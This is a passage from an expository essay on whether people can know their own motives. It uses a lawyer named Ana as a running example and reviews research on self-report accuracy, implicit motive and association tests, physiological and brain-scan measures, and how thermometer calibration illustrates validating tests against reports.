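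People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Some weighed everything and added it up, as in the example, but most took shortcuts. They might go by one attribute, treat every attribute they cared about as equally important, or consider only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. The shortcuts could be combined, which gave six possible rules. Between a third and a half of people identified their rule completely, compared with the one in six expected by chance.

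People who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who had not, which is a likelihood ratio of about 2. The ratio assumed for Ana's report was 3.

In a separate survey, Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, none predicted more, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The scientists were much better at predicting how many people would identify their whole rule, and their average guess of 36% was almost exactly right. Specialists had evidently become too sceptical about whether people know what they care about in a choice, but not about whether people know how they combine those considerations.

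Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including people's ratings of their own self-insight. If that holds more widely, Ana's description of herself as introspective is no reason to give her account extra weight.

### What the choosers knew that observers did not

Morris and colleagues next made the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. They paired each of 421 observers with someone who had already chosen homes or films. The observer saw the same pairs of options, learned which one the chooser had picked, and clicked on it too. The observer then said what the chooser had cared about and which rule she had used. The researchers paid observers more for accurate answers, but had not paid the choosers for theirs.

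Observers could learn a lot from watching, especially about homes, but the choosers still did better. The observers' average correlation with the fitted weights was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, or roughly 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to identify the whole rule correctly, though this advantage was less certain statistically.

This is privileged access, but it may not have come from observing the process of choosing directly. A woman explaining her choice of flat might draw on memories of other flats she had rented, or on knowing that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole difference between choosers and observers, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, sex and similar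 respects.

Even with those checks, someone may say to herself after a dozen choices, "I'll just take the biggest one", and later report that rule because she remembers adopting it. The observer doesn't have this evidence because she didn't say it aloud. Carruthers could accept this result, since he thinks people interpret themselves partly from inner speech. So the experiment supports the view that people have private evidence about their choices, but doesn't decide between the theories of how they use it.

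These results conflict with Nisbett and Wilson's less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers failed to mention the position of the stockings, which nobody would list as a reason for liking them. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, put every relevant attribute in a table, told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and made them wait seven seconds before each choice. People did not know they would have to report their reasons, but they had every opportunity to notice them. They also gave their reports soon after choosing and had no obvious motive to hide what they cared about. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate when nobody lists the attributes, or when they would rather not know about a bias.

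Almost all of these conditions are reversed for Ana. Nobody gave her a table with "father's approval" as one of nine attributes. She made her decision gradually over fifteen years, is explaining it long afterwards, and says she did not want to see the true reason.

Fitted weights also show which features influenced someone's choices, but not why she cared about them. Suppose Ana had chosen among a hundred job offers and consistently taken the most prestigious. She could report correctly that prestige mattered most, and the model would give it the largest weight. But neither her choices nor her report would show whether she wanted prestige for itself, for the clients it would bring or to satisfy her father. To tell these motives apart, she would need offers in which they conflicted, such as a prestigious job her father despised. If she had turned down several of those over the years and accepted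 duller work that he admired, her explanation would rest on more than her memory of being afraid.

### Can people learn to notice more?

Adam Morris, who led the study of homes and films, thinks people might become more accurate with training. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which people who were busy watching something else failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though the gorilla was easy to see for anyone who looked for it. Morris suggests that people likewise fail to report some mental processes because they are attending to something else, such as the stockings or the shocks, and that they could become conscious of these processes if they attended to them.

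He does not expect this to work for everything. No amount of attention will reveal how the brain computes depth from what the eyes take in. But someone judging how common murder is might notice that she is going by how easily examples come to mind, even if she can't tell how her memory finds them.

Much of the support for the idea comes from therapists and meditation teachers, who often say that people come to notice thoughts they used to miss. Morris admits that this is weak evidence, because their clients could be mistaken or confabulating. A few experiments also offer some support. In one, people who received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task also became better at judging their accuracy in a memory task. In another, people who went through a long guided interview about their experience showed less choice blindness. But neither result shows that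 attention made an unconscious process conscious. People might have learned to draw better inferences about themselves, and the interview could simply have helped them remember which face they had picked.

Training is also likely to be slow. In the guided interviews, people can take more than half an hour to describe a single moment, and they tend to start with theories and justifications instead. They may also notice something unpleasant and avoid thinking about it.

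Morris proposes testing the idea on an established psychological process that people rarely report, such as the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Researchers would train some people to attend to their thoughts and feelings, without telling them about this effect. They would then show both trained and untrained people unfamiliar images, some of them many times, and ask which ones they liked and why. If trained people mentioned familiarity more often, attention might explain the difference.

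They might also have become better at guessing, so Morris suggests a check. The effect disappears when people see all the repetitions of one image in a row, which few would guess. People who can really notice the influence of familiarity should report it only when the repetitions are spread out, while people who have merely learned to give familiarity as a reason would report it both times. The same check would show if a training course works by suggestion, since its graduates would claim to notice an influence that was not there.

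Researchers could also repeat the comparison with observers, training both the observers and the people making the choices. If training improved people's reports about their own choices more than it improved observers' guesses about those choices, better general theories of human behaviour would not explain the difference.

Hardly anyone has run such tests so far. If they succeeded, training might help Ana recognise what motivates her now, including a wish she habitually turns away from, as in Krickel's model of repression. It would help less with her claim about the past, because she had no such training at thirty-two.

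## Can tests detect desires that people do not report?

Psychologists can look for a person's desires without asking about them. They have people make up stories, time them as they sort words, or record their bodily and brain activity, and then infer a motive from the results. If one of these indirect tests were accurate enough, Ana could have taken it at thirty-two, while she was still telling everyone that she loved the law, and learned that she wanted to leave.

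A test score that contradicts what a person said is not enough to show that the test has detected an unreported desire, because the test may not measure desire accurately. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Even a score that did come from a desire would not show whether the person was unaware of the desire or chose not to report it.

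### Motives in made-up stories

In 1953, the psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues published a method for measuring motives from stories. In the current version, the Picture Story Exercise, a person looks briefly at a picture, such as a ship's captain talking to another man, and then has a few minutes to write a story about it. After five or six pictures, trained coders count the themes in the stories. In *Implicit Motives and Men's Perceived Constraint in Fatherhood*, coders scored a story for affiliation if a character felt close to someone or was sad about a separation, and for power if a character wanted to influence others. A captain who talks a reluctant passenger into boarding would count towards power, and one who hates saying goodbye to an old friend would count towards affiliation.

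According to *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives*, the method assumes that ambiguous pictures arouse a person's needs, which then shape what she imagines. Researchers developed the scoring rules by arousing a motive in some people and seeing how their stories changed, which provides some evidence that a temporary motive can affect what people write. This does not by itself show that someone who writes about power when no one has aroused the motive has a lasting need for it. A trial lawyer might write about power because she spends her days trying to influence judges.

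Coders usually agree about what is in a story. In *Motivational Incongruence and Well-Being at the Workplace*, agreement between two coders was 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the same person may write different stories next month. Schultheiss, Liening and Schad combined earlier studies in 2008 and estimated that the correlation between scores from two sittings falls from about 0.7 after a day to about 0.25 after ten years. A test that Ana took today would therefore reveal little about her in ten years.

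People's story scores also correlate only weakly with how they describe themselves. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples with 6,151 people who wrote stories and answered questions about their motives or goals. After correcting for random error in both measures, the average correlation was 0.13. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person who describes herself as more ambitious than average has only a 54% chance of being above average in the ambition that the stories are supposed to measure.

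McClelland thought that the correlation was low because people have two separate systems of motivation. One consists of what a person enjoys and is drawn to, which she cannot easily observe. The other consists of her values, her goals and her beliefs about herself, which she can put into a questionnaire. A sceptic can reply that the stories are just a noisy test. Random noise does reduce correlations, by an amount that depends on each test's reliability, which is 1 for a test without random error and 0 for pure noise:

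observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stories × reliability of questionnaire)

Before Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for this noise, the average correlation between the stories and the questionnaires was 0.095. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the questionnaires had a reliability of 0.8, the stories would need a reliability of about 0.05 to produce that figure. Their scores would then be almost meaningless, and scores from two sittings a day apart could not correlate at 0.7. Köllner and Schultheiss admit that they had trouble estimating the reliabilities, but their estimates would have to be very far off for noise to explain the low correlation.

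A test based on stories can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing, such as people's jobs or the novels they read. When 202 undergraduates took three indirect tests of motives, their scores on one test had little or no correlation with their scores on the others. If all three tests detected the same hidden needs, the scores should have agreed. So when stories disagree with questionnaires, that is poor evidence of a hidden system, because indirect tests also disagree with one another.

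Better evidence for McClelland's view comes from what the measures predict. According to *The added value of implicit motives for management research*, indirect measures generally predict spontaneous behaviour and effort, while questionnaires predict deliberate choices and judgements. In a study by Brunstein and Schmitt, an indirect measure of the need for achievement predicted how hard people tried to improve at a task, but their self-descriptions did not. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* (Rawolle, Schultheiss and Schultheiss, 2013) reanalysed data from 309 people and found that their personal goals matched the motives they reported but not the motives in their stories.

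If that is right, Ana could have described herself as ambitious, aimed for a partnership because she believed it, and got little pleasure from any of it. This would be a failure of self-knowledge, but not repression if she had never put her need into words. The test is also too coarse for her question. It measures broad needs for achievement, affiliation and power, and a strong need for affiliation could have made her want to teach or to stay with colleagues she liked.

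### Sorting words against the clock

The Implicit Association Test, or IAT, can focus on a more specific topic. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced it in 1998, and researchers have mostly used it to study attitudes to social groups. In a version for Ana, words would appear on a screen one at a time, and she would sort them as fast as she could with two keys. At first she would press the left key for words about law and for pleasant words, and the right key for words about teaching and for unpleasant words. Later, law and teaching would swap keys, so that teaching shared a key with pleasant words. If she were faster after the swap, researchers would infer that she associates teaching with pleasant things more strongly than she associates law with them.

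Her score is the difference between her average times, divided by how much her times vary:

score = (average time with law and pleasant paired − average time with teaching and pleasant paired) / standard deviation of her times

If she averages 820 milliseconds before the swap and 700 after it, and her times have a standard deviation of 300, her score is 0.4.

Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, report that when people take the test twice, their scores correlate at about 0.50 on average. They consider this good enough for comparing groups but not for diagnosing one person from one test. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, calculated how uncertain one person's score is. For years, the website where the public can take the test told people whether they had a weak, moderate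 or strong racial bias. The table shows how informative each label was.

| Score | Label | 95% range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 | Moderate bias in either direction |
| 0.15 | Weak | −0.21 to 0.51 | Weak bias one way to moderate bias the other way |
| 0.35 | Moderate | 0.02 to 0.68 | No bias to strong bias |
| 0.65 | Strong | 0.36 to 0.94 | Moderate to strong bias |

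The website has since changed its feedback. The ranges are also too narrow for anyone who wants to know about a lasting attitude, because Cummins and Hussey calculated them from the variation in a person's responses within one session. To include changes from one day to another, we can use a standard formula:

standard error = standard deviation of people's scores × √(1 − retest reliability)

If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the retest reliability is 0.50, the standard error of one person's score is about 0.28. Ana's score of 0.4 would have a 95% range from about −0.15 to 0.95, so she might not associate teaching with pleasant things any more than she does law.

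Averaging repeated tests gives a more reliable score, as it does with blood pressure. Greenwald and colleagues cite data in which people took the test eight times over two years, and their average scores had a reliability of 0.89. Ana could therefore get a dependable score by repeating the test, but it might not measure what she wants. She could associate teaching with pleasant things because she has seen films about inspiring teachers. Her job could also push the score the other way, because people sort unfamiliar things slowly, which can look like dislike. Gawronski (2019) warns that scores on such tests never purely reflect a bias. Some people, for instance, may find it harder to adjust when the keys change.

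The psychologists Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock raised a related objection to the racial IAT, doubting that a mere association amounts to prejudice if the person doesn't endorse it. Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald (2004), in *No Place for Nostalgia in Science*, replied that people can have attitudes they don't endorse, and that the scores predict behaviour such as unfriendliness towards Black people. Their first point is right, and it applies to desires too. But an association that did not affect behaviour would hardly count as an attitude, so the argument depends on how well the scores predict behaviour.

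Indirect tests predict behaviour weakly. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) reviewed 122 research reports and found that the test's average correlation with behaviour, judgements and bodily responses was 0.27, compared with 0.36 for self-reports. For racial attitudes, that review found a correlation of 0.24 and a later one found 0.15. Greenwald (2015) attributes most of this difference to which results the reviewers chose to include. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* found an average correlation of only 0.08 with 250 outcomes.

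How well IAT scores predict behaviour depends heavily on a study's methods. In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) found an average correlation of 0.37 in the 13 studies that best matched the test to the behaviour and met other methodological standards, and 0.02 in the six that did worst. They also found that IAT scores and self-reports each predicted something about behaviour that the other did not. But according to *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2% of the differences in people's behaviour beyond what self-reports explain.

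A motive also has to help cause what a person does, and a correlation cannot establish that. If associations cause behaviour, changing them should change behaviour. Forscher and Lai (2019) combined experiments in which researchers had tried to change people's scores, and found that changes in the scores did not account for changes in behaviour. The changes in scores may have been too small to have a visible effect. Still, we lack evidence that changing an association changes behaviour, which we would need in order to call the association a motive.

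### Can people predict their own scores?

Early on, the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji told Harvard Magazine that "speed reveals what is hidden from conscious awareness". The main evidence for this was that people's scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) often differ from what they say. In 126 studies, the average correlation between the two was 0.24. But they may differ because they measure different things. For example, a woman on a diet can say that cake is bad for her and still know that it appeals to her.

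In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues tested whether people could predict their own results. Participants learned how the test works, looked at photographs of five pairs of social groups, and predicted their score for each pair before taking the tests. Their predictions were surprisingly accurate. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 repetitions of the experiment, all run by Hahn or under his close supervision. On average, a person's five predictions correlated with their five scores at 0.56 after a statistical correction. Accuracy was higher in laboratories (0.61) than online (0.37). These correlations measure how well people predicted which of their scores would be higher than others, not how high the scores would be.

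People could predict their own test scores fairly well by guessing what most people score. To test whether people were doing this, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, had 86 people predict how strongly they associated men and women with things like mathematics, language, family and careers. Their predictions correlated with their scores at 0.63, and matched those scores better than other participants' predictions or the typical pattern did. So they knew something specific to themselves, as did the people choosing homes and films whom Morris and colleagues compared with observers.

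They may still have inferred it. Someone who knows that she prefers one group to another can guess that her fast reactions will show the same preference. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, tried to remove this clue. They gave people new attitudes through training that pushed their considered opinions one way and their fast reactions the other. People then mostly failed to predict their fast reactions. In *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*, which reports eight such experiments with 6,794 people, the average prediction followed people's considered opinions even though their IAT scores went the other way. Predictions and scores were clearly related when people's opinions and reactions happened to agree (0.38), but barely related when they conflicted (0.11).

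*A Patchier Picture Still* objects to the idea that people only infer their implicit attitudes from their behaviour, because they cannot observe how they will behave on a test they have not taken. But people often predict what they will do from what they have done, as when I predict that I will be late tomorrow because I was late all week.

*Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, a conference poster by Andreychik and Bayha (2025), reports a small result on the other side. The researchers showed some of 204 people an unfamiliar image thirty times, too briefly for them to notice it. Those people could predict their own reactions to the image, while people who had never been shown it could not. They had no considered opinion of the image to reason from, so they may have noticed a feeling. This result needs repeating before it can outweigh eight experiments,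 and the two results may both be right if people notice their fast reactions mainly when they have no opinion to rely on instead.

At thirty-two, Ana's considered opinion was that the law suited her. If someone had asked her to predict her IAT score, she might have reasoned from that opinion and got it wrong. Or she might have realised that she would find it easier to pair teaching with pleasant words. In that case, the wish wasn't fully hidden from her, and a better question would have been as useful as the test. Either way, a gap between an IAT score and a self-report doesn't show that a person is unaware of anything. Greenwald and colleagues now recommend using "implicit" to mean only that researchers have measured something indirectly.

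### Arousal and denied attraction

Sexual arousal seems like a more direct sign of desire than how someone sorts words. The best-known attempt to use it to find a hidden desire is *Is Homophobia Associated With Homosexual Arousal?* (Adams, Wright and Lohr, 1996), which studied 64 men who described themselves as exclusively heterosexual. On a questionnaire about how they felt around gay people, 35 scored as homophobic and 29 did not. Each man watched explicit videos of a man and a woman, two women, and two men, while a gauge measured the circumference of his penis.

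Both groups responded to the videos that included women. As a group, only the homophobic men also responded to the video of two men. By the researchers' cutoff, 54% of them had a definite erection during that video, compared with 24% of the other men. But the two groups gave similar ratings of how aroused they had felt.

This does not prove that homophobic men are secretly gay, as many people have claimed, because nearly half of the homophobic men did not have a definite response and about a quarter of the other men did. Adams and his colleagues also pointed out that anxiety might have caused the difference. In an earlier experiment, men who expected an electric shock had stronger erections while watching an erotic film than men who didn't. If a video of two men makes a homophobic man anxious, his anxiety could increase his response to the sexual content in general. The researchers could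 not tell this apart from attraction, because they had no independent record of which men were attracted to men.

Later studies have not settled the matter. MacInnis and Hodson (2013) used a reaction-time test of sexual attraction and found no sign that people with more same-sex attraction were more hostile to gay people. Women with more same-sex attraction were friendlier. In 2016 Boris Cheval and colleagues tracked men's eye movements and found that homophobic men looked longer at pictures of male couples only if they also had an impulsive tendency to approach such pictures. Even a longer look doesn't necessarily show attraction, because a man can also stare at something that disgusts or worries him.

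Weinstein and colleagues (2012) looked for denied same-sex attraction among students in the United States and Germany. The students sorted words and pictures as "gay" or "straight". Just before each one, the word "me" or "others" flashed on the screen for 35 milliseconds, too briefly to read consciously. Students who called themselves straight but were relatively fast to sort gay items after "me" tended to be more hostile to gay people, and they more often described their parents as controlling.

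The researchers suggested that people who grow up with controlling parents may deny an attraction and then attack it in others. This resembles Ana's account of her father. But the test measured how easily students linked themselves with the idea of being gay, and a straight man might make that link quickly because classmates had taunted him about it. The taunting could also make him hostile. The students' memories of their parents are self-reports too, so the study's case that introspection failed depends partly on introspection.

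People's reports of arousal may not match their physical responses, even when they have no reason to hide anything. A 2010 meta-analysis by Meredith Chivers and colleagues combined 132 laboratory studies with 2,505 women and 1,918 men, and found that the correlation between reported arousal and genital response was 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women. The difference shows that women are less aware of their own arousal only if the genital response is the real arousal and a woman who reports something else is wrong. In a 2005 experiment by Chivers and Michael Bailey, women had a slight genital response to a film of bonobos mating, which does not mean that they wanted to have sex with bonobos.

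A desire is an attitude towards something a person might do or have, while a genital response is a change in blood flow that can occur without desire. Men regularly have erections in their sleep whatever they are dreaming about, and people can respond physically during a sexual assault that they want to stop. People can also want sex but not respond physically because they are tired or taking medication. *Sexual Motivation (Desire)* notes that some clinical psychologists resist reducing sexual motivation to physical responses, and recommends that they use a picture-story test with eight ambiguous scenes, such as a man standing behind a woman and holding the zipper of her dress. This test would avoid confusing desire with blood flow, but would have the same problems as other story tests.

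### People who say they are calm

Ana's account is about fear as well as desire, and psychologists have looked more directly at people whose reports of fear seem to be wrong. Weinberger, Schwartz and Davidson (1979) noticed that people who say they are rarely anxious may be a mixed group. They gave male students one questionnaire about anxiety and another about how favourably they presented themselves. The second asks, for instance, whether someone has ever disliked anyone intensely, so a person who denies every ordinary fault gets a high score. The researchers called men repressors if they reported little anxiety but scored high on the second questionnaire.

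The men then completed phrases, some of them sexual or aggressive, while the researchers recorded their heart rate, sweating and muscle tension. The repressors reported less anxiety in general than the men classified as truly low in anxiety. But their bodies showed more stress, and they responded more slowly and avoided the content of the phrases more.

A racing heart doesn't prove that a person is anxious without noticing it. These men were by definition more likely to try to keep up a good impression, and that effort could have raised their heart rates. They may also have known they were nervous and declined to say so. And the bodily signs aren't always consistent. In a 2019 study of a stressful group task, Oskis and colleagues found that repressors' levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose less than other people's.

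Lambie and Baker, in *Intentional avoidance and social understanding in repressors and nonrepressors*, observed a choice, which is better evidence than a bodily sign. They asked people to give a public presentation and then gave them a chance to get out of it. Repressors were the most likely to take that chance but the least likely to explain their choice by how they felt. They didn't lack the words, since they were as likely as anyone else to use negative emotions to explain another person's behaviour in a film clip.

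Lambie and Baker conclude that repressors feel anxiety but are not aware that they feel it. Ana claims something similar about herself, that fear kept her in her job while she explained her choice in other ways. The conclusion also fits Krickel's model, in which a person feels something but turns her attention away before she can identify it. It suggests that repressors' trouble is different from that of people with alexithymia, who struggle to identify their own feelings and also do worse at recognising other people's.

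It is less clear whether the repressors were hiding their fear or didn't know about it. A man who wants to look good may say that he was too busy to give a talk even though he knows that he was scared. He has no such reason to hide the fear of a stranger in a film. Experimenters could give people a reason to report truthfully, for example by paying them for reports that match how they behave in later situations. If repressors still didn't mention fear, that would be better evidence that they didn't know about it.

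The experiment shows that behaviour can reveal a desire more plainly than a story or a reaction time can. Whatever the repressors felt, they evidently wanted to avoid the talk. Similarly, someone could have learned something about Ana's desires at thirty-two by offering her a real way out, such as a year of paid leave to train as a teacher, and seeing whether she took it. But if she refused, she might still have wanted to go and been too afraid.

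### Looking for a desire in the brain

A brain scan might detect the wish even if Ana's behaviour did not reveal it. The usual method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measures changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall with the activity of nearby brain cells. In 2011 the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom argued in the *New York Times* that people love their iPhones. His evidence was that the sight and sound of the phones activated the insula, a brain region he linked to love and compassion. More than forty neuroscientists signed a reply pointing out that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies.

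Psychologists call this kind of reasoning reverse inference. It starts from the finding that a mental state activates a brain region, and concludes from activity in that region that the mental state is present. In 2006, Russell Poldrack showed how to measure the strength of such an inference with Bayes' rule. In a database of experiments, he found that Broca's area, a region known for its role in language, was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and about 8.5% of those that did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Someone who was 50% sure that a person was processing language should therefore become 69% sure after seeing activity in Broca's area.

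That is weaker evidence than the ratio of 3 we assumed for Ana's report, even though it comes from one of the best-known links between a brain region and a mental ability. Regions that respond when people want something also respond to surprises, money and many other things. So activity there while Ana looked at a picture of a classroom could mean that she longed to teach, or that she had not expected to see one.

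The IAT, another indirect test, has also been defended with brain scans. Banaji and colleagues supported it partly by citing studies that linked its scores to activity in regions that deal with emotion. One such study found a correlation of 0.58 between racial IAT scores and amygdala activity, but it had only 12 participants. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* argues that a correlation this high is impossible. If only 20% of the variation in scores reflects real attitudes, the correlation between those attitudes and amygdala activity would have to be 0.58/√0.20, or 1.30, and no correlation can exceed 1.

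"Impossible" is too strong, because a small sample can produce a high correlation by luck. With 12 people, an observed correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.87. The study is compatible with almost no relationship or a strong one, so it is weak evidence for or against the IAT.

More recent studies use decoding, in which a computer learns which patterns of brain activity go with which mental states and then tries to identify the state from a new pattern. In 2007 John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people to decide secretly whether to add or subtract two numbers they had not yet seen. A decoder identified the hidden intention from activity in the front of the brain 71% of the time, while guessing would have been right half the time. Anita Tusche, Haynes and another colleague later scanned people who were concentrating on something else while pictures of cars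 appeared. Their brain activity predicted better than chance which cars they afterwards said they wanted to buy.

The car study comes closest to what Ana would need, since people's brains evidently responded to the cars in a way related to wanting them before anyone asked. But a slight preference for a car is not a desire someone has hidden from herself for years. The researchers could also check the decoder only against what people said afterwards.

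Researchers can now decode much richer thoughts. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues reported that they could recover the gist of a story from fMRI while a person listened to it or silently imagined telling it. Each participant had first spent about 16 hours listening to stories in the scanner. Participants could stop the decoder from working by silently counting or naming animals. In 2025, a Stanford team used electrodes implanted in people's brains because of paralysis to decode sentences they only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The team could sometimes also pick up inner speech that nobody had asked the participants to produce.

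With such a device, a researcher might have detected Ana silently saying "I want to leave" before she changed the subject. That would be strong evidence that the thought had occurred to her. But if she had repressed the wish, she would rarely have put it into words, even silently, so a decoder of inner speech would usually have missed it.

A decoder of desires would have to learn from examples of people who have a given desire and people who don't. Researchers can sort the examples by what people say or choose when the desire is an ordinary one, but they can't sort people by repressed desires without already knowing what those are. They could train the decoder on lawyers who openly want to leave and then try it on lawyers who deny it. If it classified Ana with the lawyers who want to leave while she insisted that she was happy, researchers would still have to work out whether she was mistaken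 or the decoder had picked up something else that unhappy lawyers have in common, such as a lack of sleep.

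## How much experimental confirmation should be required?

If people's reports of their desires are the only check on a test for hidden desires, it is hard to justify using the test to overrule those reports. Suppose a psychologist checks a new test in the obvious way, by giving it to many lawyers and seeing whether those who say they want to leave score higher than those who say they don't. Ana's hearer wanted a test because he doubted such reports, but this check relies on them.

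### How thermometers escaped a circle

Early thermometer makers had a similar problem, which the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in a book summarised in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes. They couldn't see temperature, so they inferred it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. But to do that they had to know how much mercury expands with each degree, which they couldn't find out without measuring the temperature in some other way. Thermometers with different liquids all agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, because their makers had marked them there, but they disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26.

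In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right liquid for a thermometer by mixing hot and cold water and calculating how warm the mixture should be. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water should have given 40. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton denied this, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

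In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made progress by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, as they must if that type is accurate. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. But air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees. Regnault could therefore reject mercury thermometers at high temperatures without knowing the true temperature.

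Chang calls the whole history an example of epistemic iteration, meaning that people start from beliefs they know to be imperfect and use the results to correct those beliefs. People first trusted their sense of hot and cold enough to accept an instrument whose reading rose when things felt hotter. Then they used the instrument to correct their senses. A cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. Chang compares this to looking through his scratched glasses and noticing the scratches.

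Regnault never proved that air thermometers were right. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out, he could always have varied something else, and at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough. His method also didn't guarantee an answer. Two types of thermometer might each have given consistent readings but disagreed with each other, or no type might have been consistent.

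### Can tests of motives correct reports?

The neuroscientist Morten Overgaard thinks that a test of experience can't overrule the kind of report it depends on. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, disagrees. His main example is a computer program that uses brain scans to estimate how much pain people feel when something hot touches them. Scientists needed people's reports to develop it. But Pauen argues that they could train such a program on large differences in pain, which people report reliably, and then find that it also detects small differences that people miss. He claims only that this is possible in principle.

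Pauen also describes people with Anton's syndrome, who are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see. They hold out the wrong hand when a doctor offers to shake hands, and they describe a tie he isn't wearing. Scans show severe damage to the areas needed for vision. Doctors are right to reject these reports, even though they learned what those areas do partly from other patients' reports. But we have good reason to believe badly wounded people who say they feel no pain, because under stress the spinal cord can block pain signals before they reach the brain. Pauen advises looking for the explanation that best fits all the evidence, preferably one that also explains why some of the evidence was misleading.

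Researchers could try this with desires. Morris and colleagues found that people are fairly good at saying what they cared about in simple choices, so researchers could develop a test using desires of that kind. They could then find lawyers whose scores contradict what they say, offer all of them an easy way out of the law, and see who accepts. If the scores predicted who accepted better than the lawyers' reports did, the test would have corrected those reports, much as thermometers corrected people's sense of warmth.

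We can expect less success than Regnault had, for three reasons. First, he could assume that a flask of air has only one temperature at a time, so two different readings could not both be right. Ana may have wanted both to stay and to leave, in which case a test and a report could disagree without either being wrong. Second, he could heat another thermometer to the same point, but nobody can test Ana at thirty-two again. Third, researchers can cause pain with a hot plate, or hunger by withholding lunch, and check a test against the result, but they don't know how to give someone a repressed wish to leave the law. A test that works on ordinary wishes might therefore fail on repressed ones.

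### What counts as a valid test

Psychologists face the same circle whenever they measure something they can't observe directly. Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, finds it in attempts to measure quality of life. Psychologists usually respond by trying to establish construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that researchers with no independent record to compare a test with should work out what would follow if it measured the right thing, and check as many of those consequences as they can.

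If a test measures a wish to leave the law, people who score high should be more likely to take an easy opportunity to leave, and their scores should fall once they have left. Scores should not depend much on how fast someone reads or how well they slept. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that different methods of measuring the same thing should agree with each other, and more closely than tests of different things that use the same method. If a story test of the wish to leave correlated better with a story test of loneliness than with a reaction-time test of the wish to leave, the first test would probably be measuring something about how people write stories.

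This is a sensible standard, but researchers can protect a bad test from it. Suppose lawyers with high scores turn down the easy way out. The researchers could conclude that the test doesn't work, or they could save it by saying that these lawyers are too frightened to act on their wish. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses together, so we can always save one by giving up another. To prevent this, researchers should say before the experiment which results would make them give up the test. If they blame fear, they should also show that the lawyers were afraid, for example by removing the threat and seeing whether more of them leave.

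Agreement between methods can mislead too. An exhausted lawyer might write gloomy stories about work, sort words about law slowly, and say that she wants to quit. The three methods would agree, but they could all be measuring her exhaustion rather than her motives. In practice, though, the indirect tests of motives described earlier hardly agree with each other.

### What is a report data about?

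Good tests are hard to get, so scientists have to decide how to treat the reports they already have. One view is that science should rest only on data anyone can check, which was the lesson of early psychologists' deadlock over whether people can think without images.

This rule still allows introspective reports as evidence, because anyone can check that Ana said she had wanted to leave, even if only she can check how she feels. A contributor to *The unreliability of introspection*, an online discussion, says that scientists begin to gather data only after a person has made the report, so their method is public. Similarly, we can all read a thermometer, though nobody can see the heat it measures. We still have to decide how accurate the report is. *Scientific Methods Must Be Public* agrees that the central question is when, and how far, people's reports of their experience can be trusted.

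Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, recommends that scientists start by leaving open whether a report is true. His method, heterophenomenology, treats reports as data about what people believe about their own experience. He doesn't discuss motives, but we can extend the method to them. A psychologist would write down "Ana believes that she had wanted to leave for years", and then try to explain why she believes it. The explanation may be that she did want to leave, or that a therapist suggested the idea to her. Dennett admits that this reserve can be creepy, because the scientist records what people say without accepting it as true.

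He defends it with a famous experiment. When people have to decide whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, they usually say that they mentally turn one of the drawings around. Roger Shepard tested these reports by timing people, and found that the further they had to turn the drawing, the longer they took, at a rate of about 60 degrees per second. Other psychologists then proposed different explanations of the same times, which they could not have done if Shepard had simply believed the reports.

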